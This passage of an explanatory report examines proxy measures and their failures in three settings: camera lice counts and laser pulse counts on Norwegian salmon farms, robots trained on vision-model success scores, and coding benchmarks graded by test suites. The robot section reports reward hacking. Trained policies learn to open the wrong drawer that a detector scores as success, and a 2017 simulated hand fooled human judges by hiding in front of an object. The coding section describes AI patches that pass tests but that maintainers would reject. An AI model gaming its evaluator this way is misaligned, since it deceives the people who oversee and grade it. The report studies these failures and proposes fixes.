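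The institute is therefore measuring the error in the reference count, in a project that runs from January 2026 to March 2027. It will compare different counters, capture methods and repeated counts of the same cage. Until the institute reports its results, nobody can say exactly how much of the difference between a camera count and a standardised count comes from camera error.

#### The standard and certification

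Standards Norway, the national standards body, has a committee working on a standard for automatic counting. The committee aimed to finish in the first half of 2026, and the text was still a draft in February. The committee has removed validation from the standard, and Mattilsynet plans to put validation requirements into regulations instead. An accredited body would then certify equipment that met both the standard and the regulations, and a third party would check that the equipment kept working. This division makes sense if the regulations are adopted. Without them, the standard would cover how a camera should report lice but not whether it finds them.

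Regular checks after certification are essential, because suppliers keep updating their models. A certificate for one version says little about the next.

#### Reporting counts directly

Even accurate camera counts can mislead if the company chooses which ones to send. In late 2025 Mattilsynet, together with OptoScale and the certification company DNV, built and tested a prototype that receives counts automatically. The report would give daily figures for each cage, one for adult female lice and one for other mobile lice. It would also identify the camera and the model version, and grade how certain the figure was.

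Mattilsynet (2026) says it wants daily figures because a company that reported one day a week could pick the day with the fewest lice. Suppose a cage has 0.21 adult females per fish, which is over the spring limit, and the camera's daily figures scatter around that with a standard deviation of 0.015. The lowest of seven independent daily figures will average about 0.19, which is under the limit. The company could then report a genuine figure that wrongly shows the cage as compliant.

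The prototype closes this gap only in part. Companies may send data through their own platforms instead of having the supplier send it directly. Whoever submits a count can later change or delete it, and if two reports cover the same cage and day, the later one applies. Submitters need some way to correct mistakes, but to make sure that figures are unaltered, the authority would have to keep every version and ask for the reason for each change. It also hasn't decided how much camera downtime to accept. A camera that tends to break down in weeks with many lice would have the same effect as a missing report.

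Nobody has tested the system in daily use either. Farmers didn't want to share identifiable data with the regulator, so the participants replayed old data with the names of farms and companies hidden. The test showed that Mattilsynet can receive the figures, but it couldn't show whether companies would send them all.

The farmers' reluctance is understandable, because cameras usually count more lice than people do. A company that adopts them early may have to treat its fish while a neighbour with the same number of lice and a hand count does not. Regulators chose the limits of 0.5 and 0.2 when everybody counted by hand, so keeping them as counts detect a larger share of the lice makes the rule stricter without anyone having decided that it should be. Mattilsynet could require every farm to switch to cameras on the same date, or set a separate limit for camera counts during the transition.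 A separate limit would need a conversion factor between the two methods, which the Bergen thesis shows is hard to estimate from farm reports.

#### The proposed louse quota

Even a perfect count of lice per fish would be an imperfect proxy for infestation pressure on wild fish. *The environmental effectiveness of sea lice regulation* found that stricter limits had lowered lice levels on Norwegian farms but had not reduced that pressure. More frequent treatment had also harmed the farmed salmon and raised their death rate. Underreporting may explain part of the fall on farms. But the fall could also have been real, since if an industry halves the lice on each fish and doubles the number of fish, it releases as many larvae as before.

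A government white paper from 2025 therefore raised the possibility of a quota on the total number of lice. The original idea was to limit the larvae that farms release. In June 2026 a group of Norwegian researchers advised counting adult females instead, because that quota would be easier for farmers to predict and for inspectors to enforce. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Lusekvote* (2026) gives their estimates of how many adult females there can be at any time if lice are to kill fewer than 10% of wild fish. For salmon, the middle estimates run from about 0.9 million to 4 million, depending on the production area. For sea trout, which stay near the coast longer, they run from about 80,000 to 1.25 million.

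These totals are stricter than the present rule. An area with 20 million farmed salmon could obey the spring limit of 0.2 adult female lice per fish and still have 4 million of them. That is the most any area could have under the salmon estimates and more than three times the highest figure for sea trout.

A quota would bring the count closer to the intended quantity, but it would also require counting the fish in each cage. Companies report fish numbers only monthly, and Mattilsynet says a quota would need them daily. An error in either count would make the total wrong. With the hand-count recall of 0.73 estimated earlier, an area that reported exactly its quota would have about 37% more lice than the quota allowed.

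## Salmon farms: lasers that fire at detected parasites

Some underwater cameras that count salmon lice also aim a laser at them. Stingray Marine Solutions, the company whose images the Bergen thesis used, has sold such a system since 2014. By the end of 2025 it was running in cages that held 112 million salmon and trout, according to Stingray's *Fish Health Report 2025*. Each unit records how often its laser fires, which is easy to mistake for the number of lice killed.

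The unit is about the size of a refrigerator and hangs under a buoy in the cage. The European Patent Office's *Esben Beck* describes how it works. Two cameras film the passing fish, and software finds any lice on them in about seven milliseconds. A computer then predicts the fish's path and turns mirrors to point a green laser at the louse. The dark louse absorbs the light and heats up, while the salmon's shiny scales reflect it. The laser can fire up to five times a second and works at 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Stingray recommends two units for most cages.

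### From a pulse to fewer lice

A pulse removes a louse only if the software has picked out a real louse, the beam hits it and the louse dies. Let *P* be the number of pulses in a day, *t* the share aimed at real lice, *h* the share of those that hit, and *k* the share of hits that kill. The number of lice killed, *K*, is then

$$K = P \times t \times h \times k$$

Suppose the laser fires 20,000 pulses, 80% of them are aimed at lice, 80% of those hit, and half of the hits are fatal. The laser then kills 6,400 lice. If only a quarter of the hits are fatal, it kills 3,200, but the pulse count is still 20,000. The calculation also assumes that the laser never shoots the same louse twice.

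| Step | Can the machine count it? |
|---|---|
| The laser fires | Yes, exactly |
| The target is a louse | Roughly, from photos, with some detector error |
| The beam hits the louse | Roughly, from photos taken before and after the pulse |
| The louse dies | No, because the fish swims away |
| Fish carry fewer lice | Partly: the cameras can count lice, but not the lice there would have been without the laser |

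John Arne Breivik, who runs Stingray, said in DW's *Fighting sea lice with "Star Wars"*, "We can actually document every single louse we have shot." The photos he pointed to were taken moments before the laser fired, so they show that lice were targeted but not that they died. A second photo taken right after the pulse can confirm a hit. But a salmon passes the machine in only a second or two, and nobody sees what happens to the louse afterwards.

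The number of pulses therefore measures the laser's actions rather than their results, which are measured in lice per fish. Such a count is exact and available immediately, but it measures success only if the later steps work.

### What Stingray does with pulse counts

Stingray's *Fish Health Report 2024* (2025) gives a total of 25.1 billion pulses for 2024, up from 11.2 billion in 2023 and 6.6 billion in 2022. The totals appear in a table of "operational data", next to the numbers of fish, cages and laser units. Stingray also feeds pulses, fish passings and hit rates into a model that predicts louse numbers and helps farms decide how many units they need.

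Neither use makes pulses the system's formal objective. The company lists five aims, including fewer adult female lice and fewer treatments by other methods, and none mentions pulses. The summary of key results in its 2025 report has no pulse total.

A pulse doesn't equal a dead louse in the model either. In one worked example, each of two lasers needs 89,000 fish passings a day, at 0.8 pulses per passing, just to hold adult female lice steady at 0.35 per fish. Together, the lasers fire about 142,000 pulses a day, which in a cage of 160,000 fish would be about two and a half for every adult female louse.

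Software updates make pulse totals even harder to interpret. In 2024 Stingray improved the detector that triggers the laser. The new version found 27% more real lice and made 50% fewer false detections. Suppose the old version triggered 1,000 pulses, 600 at lice and 400 at other things. The new one would trigger 762 at lice and 200 at other things, so the pulse count would fall by 4% even though the laser fired at more lice. If 800 of the old version's pulses had been at lice, the count would have risen by 12%.

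Stingray's staff used to review 100 random detections per unit by hand to work out a "hit rate". As the number of units grew, they checked fewer images less often. By 2024 the company had replaced these checks with software that flags faulty units, and it now reports results such as treatments avoided. Results are better to report than hit rates, but if lice numbers stay high while the laser keeps firing, a hit rate checked by people would help explain why.

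### The trial of 2018 to 2019

That happened in the trial that Bui, Geitung and colleagues reported in *Salmon lice survive the straight shooter*. The trial ran for 54 days, from December 2018 to January 2019, on a commercial farm in western Norway with six cages of about 160,000 young salmon each. Every second cage had two lasers, and the other three had none. All six were snorkel cages, which keep salmon below the surface water where most louse larvae drift but let them swim up for air through a 16-metre-deep tube.

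Roughly every two weeks, the researchers took 20 to 50 fish from each cage, killed them and counted their lice under water. They included any lice that had come off in the anaesthetic, so this reference count was more careful than a farm's weekly count.

After the first week, the two cages that kept both lasers averaged between about 17,500 and 21,700 pulses a day. The third cage lost a laser to repairs on day 34. At the end, the cages with lasers had 1.26 mobile lice (adults and adolescents) per fish, and the cages without them had 1.25. The figures for adult females alone were 0.17 and 0.15. The lasers did not measurably harm the salmon's skin or eyes.

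Bui and colleagues then calculated the effect the pulses should have had. On day 11, one cage held 160,378 fish with about 0.14 mobile lice each, or some 22,900 lice. Its lasers had been firing 8,718 pulses a day, or 0.38 per louse. The lowest ratio, 0.04, came from the last sample in the cage with one laser. If every pulse had killed a different louse, the lasers would have removed 4% to 38% of the mobile lice each day.

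An effect that large would have been obvious. Suppose lice arrived at a steady rate that would bring an untreated cage to 1.25 per fish after 54 days. Removing 16% of the lice each day, the average of the 12 ratios in the study, would have left about 0.15 per fish. Even removing 4% a day would have left about 0.5.

The trial could still have missed a smaller benefit. With three cages in each group, the standard errors of the final averages were 0.08 and 0.20, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference includes a reduction of around half. On the same assumptions, perhaps one pulse in five could have killed a louse without a detectable difference in the final counts. Bui and colleagues calculated that they had enough data to detect an effect, but they treated repeated samples from the same cage as separate replicates, which overstates how much independent data six cages provide. The trial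 is strong evidence against the maker's reported claim that nearly every pulse works, but much weaker evidence that lasers have no effect.

#### Wrong targets or surviving lice

The researchers could not say why so many pulses failed. The software might have been firing at things that weren't lice, or the pulses might have hit lice without killing them. The researchers had no access to data on what the lasers had aimed at. They occasionally found live lice, still attached to the fish, with surface damage that a laser could have caused. Some hits therefore probably weren't fatal, but the researchers couldn't tell how common that was from a handful of damaged lice, and pulses fired at other things, such as specks of dirt, would have left no evidence to find.

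The two explanations call for different repairs. If the laser fires at the wrong things, that is detector error, and better training images might fix it. If the machine correctly records a hit but the louse survives, that is a proxy gap, and fixing it would take a stronger pulse or a shorter range. Researchers could measure how much each problem contributes by firing the laser at lice on fish in a tank and checking those lice a few days later.

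The pulse count did not even reliably indicate how many lice were present. On day 11, the laser cage with the fewest pulses had almost four times as many lice as either of the other two laser cages.

### The maker's objections

Breivik called the results "misleading". He said that fewer than 1% of Norwegian sites used this type of cage and that it made the lasers hard to position, according to Fletcher's *Stingray defends louse laser's track record*. The salmon also swam in a pattern the software hadn't been trained on, and at 250 to 400 grams they were too small to shoal normally.

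These are good reasons not to assume that the result holds in ordinary cages, but they don't explain the result as well. A badly placed laser should fire less, but these lasers fired thousands of times a day. Unfamiliar swimming might have made the software pick the wrong targets or aim inaccurately, which would be a distribution shift that the pulse count did not reveal.

Stingray has since written that the trial took place without its involvement and that the system was not used as intended. The first claim contradicts the trial's own account, in which Stingray's service team helped install the lasers and its staff in Oslo ran them every day. One of the researchers worked for the company that owned the farm and helped pay for the trial.

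Stingray also cites laser-damaged lice found during routine counts as direct evidence that the laser kills. But the laser had failed to remove them from the fish, and the damaged lice in the trial were alive.

A better argument for the company is that its lasers now fire far more often. Dividing the 2024 pulse total by the largest number of fish in laser cages that year gives about 0.84 pulses per fish per day, roughly seven times the rate in the trial's two fully equipped cages. Most of those pulses can't have killed a separate louse, because each salmon would have had to pick up more than 300 lice in a year. Fish without lasers in the trial gained about eight a year, and although open cages in summer are worse, they are unlikely to be nearly 40 times worse. But the lasers could be useful even if the pulse total were 50 times the number of dead lice. Each fish would still lose about six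 lice a year, which matters a great deal when the legal limit is 0.5 adult females per fish.

### The coastwide study

In *Control of salmon lice through optical delousing in commercial salmonid aquaculture*, Worm, Bulla and colleagues (2025) examined whether lasers are useful in ordinary cages. They used public records from the whole Norwegian coast for 2023 to check whether each site had lasers and whether it treated its fish for lice in some other way, for every week that it held fish. Sites with lasers were 50% less likely to use another treatment in a given week. A conference summary, *Control of parasitic salmon lice Lepeophtheirus salmonis through optical laser-delousing* (Worm, Bulla and colleagues, 2025), gives the weekly chances at a sea temperature of 10°C as 10.1% without lasers and 5.06% with them. Laser sites also relied less on cleaner fish, and there was no sign that they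 had more lice.

Fewer treatments benefit the salmon, but the comparison was not an experiment. Farms chose whether to buy lasers, and the ones that did may differ in other ways. Stingray says the same sites needed about as many treatments as others before lasers were on the market. That is useful evidence against a lasting difference between sites, but it doesn't rule out the effects of other changes made when the lasers were introduced. For example, many customers now employ full-time operators to watch their cages, and those operators may catch other problems early too.

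Three of the four researchers work for Stingray, and the fourth, Jan Bulla, is a statistician at the University of Bergen. The company has an interest in the result, so a replication would be useful, and it should be feasible because the treatment records are public.

A harder problem is that the outcome depends on louse counts. Farms treat their fish when the count nears the limit, and many laser sites have permission to count with Stingray's cameras instead of by hand. Stingray reports that between 2021 and 2024 its cameras recorded an average of 0.208 adult females per fish, compared with 0.16 in the official hand counts. Higher counts should trigger more treatments, which would make the lasers look worse than they are. On the other hand, camera counts are less noisy, so fewer sites would cross the limit by chance, and a farmer who has paid for lasers may wait longer before treating. Nobody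 knows which effect is larger. The finding that laser sites had no more lice relies on the same reported counts. A fairer test would have the same team make standardised counts at sites with and without lasers.

Later results are less impressive. In 2024, laser sites needed more treatment weeks than other sites in two production areas. For 2025, Stingray estimates a weekly chance of treatment of 8% with lasers and 12% without, so the gap had shrunk from a half to a third. The company attributes the greater need for treatment mainly to warmer seas. But both years' estimates assume water at 10°C, so the temperature in the week of treatment can't explain the change, although earlier warmth or lice from neighbouring farms might. The gap may also have shrunk because the first customers were the farms best suited to lasers. Laser sites' share of all production weeks rose from 10.9% to 23.2% between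 the two years.

In 2025, laser sites accounted for 23.2% of production weeks and 13.1% of treatment weeks, so they treated about half as often as other sites. Stingray's temperature-adjusted model estimates that they treated only a third less often, probably in part because many laser sites are in the colder north. Adjusting for other differences, such as the age of the fish, could shrink the gap further or widen it.

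No independent evaluation of the laser from 2025 or 2026 is known. The Norwegian Veterinary Institute's *LiceDefence, et system som tiltrekker seg og dreper pelagiske larver av lakselus* (2026) reports a trial of a different device, which attracts and kills louse larvae, but its design would also suit the laser. The institute divided six cages into two groups and alternated which group had the device switched on, so that each group could be compared with itself. A laser trial could do the same in ordinary cages, with the people counting lice unaware of which lasers are on. Each on or off period would have to last several weeks, because lice that survive one period are still on the fish when the next begins.

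## Robots trained on a camera's judgement of success

A robot trained by reinforcement learning changes its behaviour to raise a score, unlike Stingray's laser, which fires at whatever its software marks as a louse but doesn't learn to fire more often. The robot attempts a task in front of a camera, and a vision model scores the video against a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer". The training software then adjusts the robot's policy to make the movements in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

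One training run can take thousands of attempts, which is a lot for people to judge, so developers want an automatic detector of success. Here the detector is a vision model that scores each attempt. If each score is the estimated probability that the attempt succeeded, the sum of the scores is an estimated count of successes, and training pushes that count up. The intended quantity is the number of attempts in which the robot did what it was instructed to do.

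### Earlier detectors

The first detectors were simple physical checks. When Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google trained a group of robot arms to grasp objects in 2016, each arm checked whether its fingers had stopped before closing fully. It also compared photos of the bin from before and after it dropped whatever it was holding. Checks like these suit only one kind of task and can be fragile. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tracking coloured pixels in part of an image to decide whether an object is in place.

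A success classifier is more flexible because it learns from example images what a finished task looks like. In 2019, Avi Singh and colleagues also had the robot occasionally ask a person whether particular images showed success, so the classifier could learn from situations the robot had reached.

People also misjudge success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case from 2017 in which people watched a simulated hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learnt to stop between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. This was policy influence, because the hand had learnt to move to a position where the judges' false-positive rate was high. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

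### RoboReward and Robometer

In 2026 two research groups released success detectors meant to work for many robots and tasks. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained an existing vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on about 45,000 scored robot videos. The trained model rates an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot hadn't carried out. On 2,831 videos with scores checked by people, the larger version of RoboReward was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of the 22 models compared.

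Lee and colleagues then used the detector to train a real robot arm. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person judged every attempt instead, the arm reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. In simulation, detectors that were more accurate on stored videos also produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers concluded that this accuracy is an effective guide to how training will turn out.

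In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recorded attempts from 21 types of robot, including many failures. The model estimates how far the task has progressed in each frame and how likely it is to be complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which attempt was better. In one test on a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward reached 55%.

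Liang and colleagues traced that difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. They had trained Robometer to give no credit when the video and the instruction came from different tasks, which probably helped it avoid this mistake. Robometer is now easy to obtain, since Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* documents it as part of the company's LeRobot software library.

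### The drawer experiment

*CriticHack*, published in October 2026, tested what robots learn from these scores. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm when the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer opening if the robot didn't open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one out by more than another 20 mm. The reference count came from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, while Robometer received only eight images and the instruction.

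The experimenters started with a policy that had learnt from demonstrations. They trained five copies of it on Robometer's success probability and, as a control, five on how far the middle drawer had really opened. Each copy made 5,040 attempts in training. They also trained three copies on RoboReward, then tested every policy on the same 512 simulated starts.

| Training score | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
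|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. The control's success rose by 13.9 points, while its wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.6, which could be chance. The result held when the experimenters repeated the comparison with three more runs of each kind. Across all eight runs, Robometer training produced 8.3 points more wrong-drawer openings than the control, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 11.6.

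The last two columns show results from running policies trained in simulation on a real arm and a real cabinet of the same dimensions, with 120 trials for each row. The gap between Robometer and the control was 14.2 points, with a wide confidence interval of about 4 to 25 points. But the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials each, while no control policy did so more than five times. This is good evidence that the behaviour carries over from simulation to a real robot, though a test with one arm and one cabinet can't show how common such behaviour is.

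Robometer confuses the two drawers even on the starting policy's attempts, which is detector error. Training then adds policy influence, because it leads the robot to make more of the attempts that Robometer misjudges. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave wrong-drawer openings an average score of 0.61 and other failures about 0.18. If those averages stayed the same, the new mix of failures alone would raise the average score of a failed attempt from 0.25 to 0.33. The detector's false-positive rate can therefore rise even if it scores any given video the same as before.

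### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, developers usually check whether the detector can separate successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539, barely better than guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-drawer openings.

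The overall figure is an average, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Wrong-drawer openings made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, and Robometer's AUROC against the other 83% was 0.914:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, its overall AUROC would have been about 0.76. So the finding that accurate detectors produce better robots may be true in general, but choosing a detector by its overall accuracy may not prevent a mistake that is rare in the test videos.

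The experimenters also rescored stored attempts under different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", every score fell sharply, so Robometer uses the instruction to identify the type of task. But when it was "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one. The mismatched examples in Robometer's training probably didn't teach it to distinguish between the drawers because they came from different tasks, and a model can tell a cup from a drawer without learning which drawer is which. *CriticHack* recommends adding examples of the same action on another object in the same scene.

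The other usual check is whether the success rate rises during training. It did, because most of the starting policy's failures were attempts that achieved very little, and training turned some of these into successes and others into wrong-drawer openings. In five runs from a different starting policy, 302 such failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings.

### How training reweights attempts

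Developers often penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Under a standard form of this penalty, the best policy has a known formula. If π₀(τ) is the probability that the starting policy makes attempt τ, and *r*(τ) is the attempt's score, the new probability is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows more change, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each attempt's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

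The table applies the formula to the drawer task with β set to 0.5. For simplicity, every attempt gets the average score for its type.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Factor | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.618 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.476 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.4% |

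The products add up to 2.08, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The results are close to the measured 27.4%, 25.0% and 47.6%, though partly because 0.5 is a convenient choice of β. *CriticHack* did the calculation more carefully, using each attempt's own score and setting β to match the average rise in score over all eight runs. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2, compared with measured rises of 10.0 and 10.2. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing attempts occur, whereas real training also creates new behaviour.

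As the example suggests, wrong-drawer openings can become more common even if they score lower than successes. With gentle training, they only need to score above the average of the attempts they can replace. The average for all attempts was 0.32, and wrong-drawer openings scored nearly twice that.

Stronger training favours whichever outcome has the highest scores. This happened in a restricted version of the task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise from which the policy generates its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Robometer's makers count an attempt as a success if the probability of success is above 0.6. Across the restricted runs, this test accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer openings. Unlike the failure in the main experiment, this one was visible in the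 success rate.

### Testing a detector on the policy's own failures

A developer can apply the rule before training because it depends only on the starting policy's attempts. The developer runs the starting policy, sorts its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and compares the average score of each group. This took between 120 and 512 attempts in *CriticHack*, about a tenth of a training run or less. If no simulator can sort the attempts, a person can sort them from the videos.

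In a stricter test, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. Before training, the experimenters therefore predicted that Robometer's scores would lead to more wrong stacks when a nearly identical red decoy stood in the second position, but not in two other arrangements.

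All three predictions were right. In the flagged arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two arrangements, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to 88% and 84%. Training on true success eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements.

Applying the rule still takes some understanding of the policy, because the developer has to decide which attempts a failure can replace. On the drawer task, a failure could replace any attempt. In stacking, the robot was choosing between two cubes, so the experimenters compared wrong stacks only with correct ones. If they had compared wrong stacks with all attempts, as on the drawer task, the rule would have wrongly flagged the arrangement with the two red cubes swapped, where wrong stacks averaged about 0.52 and all attempts 0.34. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine main studies, and the experimenters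 had made seven of them before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the same team chose the comparisons each time.

The check also finds only the failures that somebody thought to sort for. A developer who sorted attempts into just "success" and "failure" would have missed the wrong-drawer attempts. Watching the highest-scoring failures first takes little effort and helps show which categories are needed.

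### Repairing the score

The experimenters' fix removes the credit a robot earns for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, software copies the simulator's record of the scene, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and redraws the eight images. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the images show it reaching towards a cabinet where nothing has moved.

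On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points for policies trained this way, and wrong-drawer openings rose by 1.9 points, about the same as the control. On the real robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done badly, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The benefit came from resetting the objects, since redrawing the images without moving anything back didn't help.

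A simpler repair gave no score whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, but this made things worse. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so nearly all of them would have earned no reward under this rule. After training, only 25 of 512 attempts succeeded.

Redrawing the images requires a simulator that records where everything is and a list of the objects named in each instruction. No one has to label outcomes, but such a simulator can often check success directly, and training on true completion worked just as well. The repair is therefore most useful when writing a success rule for each task would be harder than listing the objects in it. It can't be used in this form for training on a real robot, because existing footage of a real drawer can't be redrawn with the drawer back in its earlier position. Video-editing software might be able to do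 this, but its mistakes would give the robot something new to exploit.

Some tasks, such as "Clear a space for the plate", also require the robot to move objects that the instruction doesn't name, and resetting the scene would erase that work. The repair would not have helped with the simulated hand of 2017, which moved no other object. And because the redrawn images hide everything that happens to unnamed objects, the robot loses no points for knocking over a glass on its way to the drawer.

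Real robots could instead use a small success classifier trained on labelled attempts. *CriticHack* built one for the drawer task from 384 attempts, including some by policies that had already trained on learned scores. The classifier gave wrong-drawer openings a below-average score. From the second starting policy, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings, while training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could label 384 videos in about a day. However, every new task needs its own classifier, and general detectors were supposed to avoid that work.

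### Inflated scores and weak signals

A detector can also fail by giving too little credit. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares the success a detector reported with the success the robot achieved. When reported success is high and true success is low, the robot has learnt to inflate the score, and the detector needs to be harder to fool. When both are low, the signal was too weak or too noisy for the robot to learn from, and the detector needs to notice small steps forward.

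The detector SOLE-R1 writes out its reasoning about what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Its developers tested it on 40 tasks with robots that began by moving at random. Learning from that start is much harder than improving a policy that already works sometimes. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini 3 Pro. Those two models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

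Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts and attributed 42% of GPT-5's failures to detecting a success that hadn't happened, but only 9% of SOLE-R1's. Missing brief events, such as a latch releasing, accounted for 34% of SOLE-R1's failures and 14% of GPT-5's. Training SOLE-R1 without videos of real failures made it easier to fool, and training it without the written reasoning made its signal flatter and noisier.

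The drawer experiment doesn't fit neatly into either category, because true success and the inflated part of the score rose together. Comparing reported and true success would show that the robot had improved, and the gap between the two figures could be mistaken for poor calibration. Someone still has to examine the failures to find the wrong drawers.

Gumbsch and colleagues show how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. They left the vision model unchanged and rewrote its instruction. A second model proposed new wordings, and software tested each on clips from a few demonstrations, usually three, keeping a wording if it improved this total:

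$$\text{share of non-successes rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

On a task that required a robot to pick up and place a can, the original instruction gave a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 26.1%. The false positives often occurred because the model reported success as soon as the robot had lifted the can. The best rewritten instruction eliminated false positives but reduced recall to 68.8%. Those figures come from the same clips the software used to choose the wording, so they are probably too favourable.

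The trade-off was still worthwhile. Turning a failure into a success raises the expected score by recall minus the false-positive rate. That difference fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, while robots no longer received a reward for merely lifting the can. Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better in simulation. On the real task of putting a lid on a pot, their success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 points higher than with the original wording.

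Because recall has so little weight, however, an instruction that never reports success scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, even though a robot can learn nothing from it. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered after reaching such an instruction, so they ran it ten times for each task and kept the best result.

Their method would probably miss the wrong drawer too. The non-successes in its clips are the unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, so none shows the robot completing the action on another object. Some of the chosen wordings also fit the demonstrations oddly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because of how it looked next to the gripper, which could mislead the model in a scene that also contained a red stick. Adding labelled failures from the starting policy to the clips would be a simple way to test for both problems before training.

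## Coding benchmarks: tests passed and work a maintainer would accept

Programmers could check success automatically, by running tests, long before robot developers could. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result, and a test suite is a project's collection of tests. Many coding benchmarks use test suites to grade AI models, and a model's score is the share of tasks on which its code passes. AI companies quote these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to decide what to buy.

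### How a repository becomes a benchmark

A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes. In an open-source project, people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Somebody then proposes a change to the code (a patch) in a pull request, usually with tests to show that it works. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge the patch into the official code.

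OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds its tasks from resolved issues in 12 Python projects. For each task, a model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The other set passed both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

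Many of the original tasks were faulty. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, three engineers per task, and kept 500 tasks. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard benchmark for coding models.

Here the test suite is the detector and the model is the policy. People who quote the score usually want to know how much real programming work a model can do, and the number of its patches a maintainer would merge is a closer measure of that. By this measure, a test suite produces a false positive when it passes a patch a maintainer would reject, and a false negative when it fails one a maintainer would merge. Both errors are likely because the tests come from pull requests whose authors wanted to check one particular change, not to grade other people's solutions.

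### What maintainers accepted

The most direct comparison of the two counts is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 had failed, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers were not told who or what had written any of the patches.

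The human patches provide a baseline, because reviewers differ and sometimes reject even good work. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted ones. Together, these two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and that maintainers accepted its patches on about 22.7%. The adjustment then works like this:

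$$\frac{22.7}{0.68} \approx 33.4, \qquad 57.6 - 33.4 = 24.2$$

For every 100 tasks, about 58 attempts pass the tests, and maintainers would merge about 33. About 24 of the 67 attempts they would not merge still pass the tests, a false-positive rate of roughly 36%.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If the projects' standards have risen since they merged the human patches, some of those patches deserve rejection today, and the unadjusted gap is closer to the truth. But a maintainer may have recognised human patches already in the project's code, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

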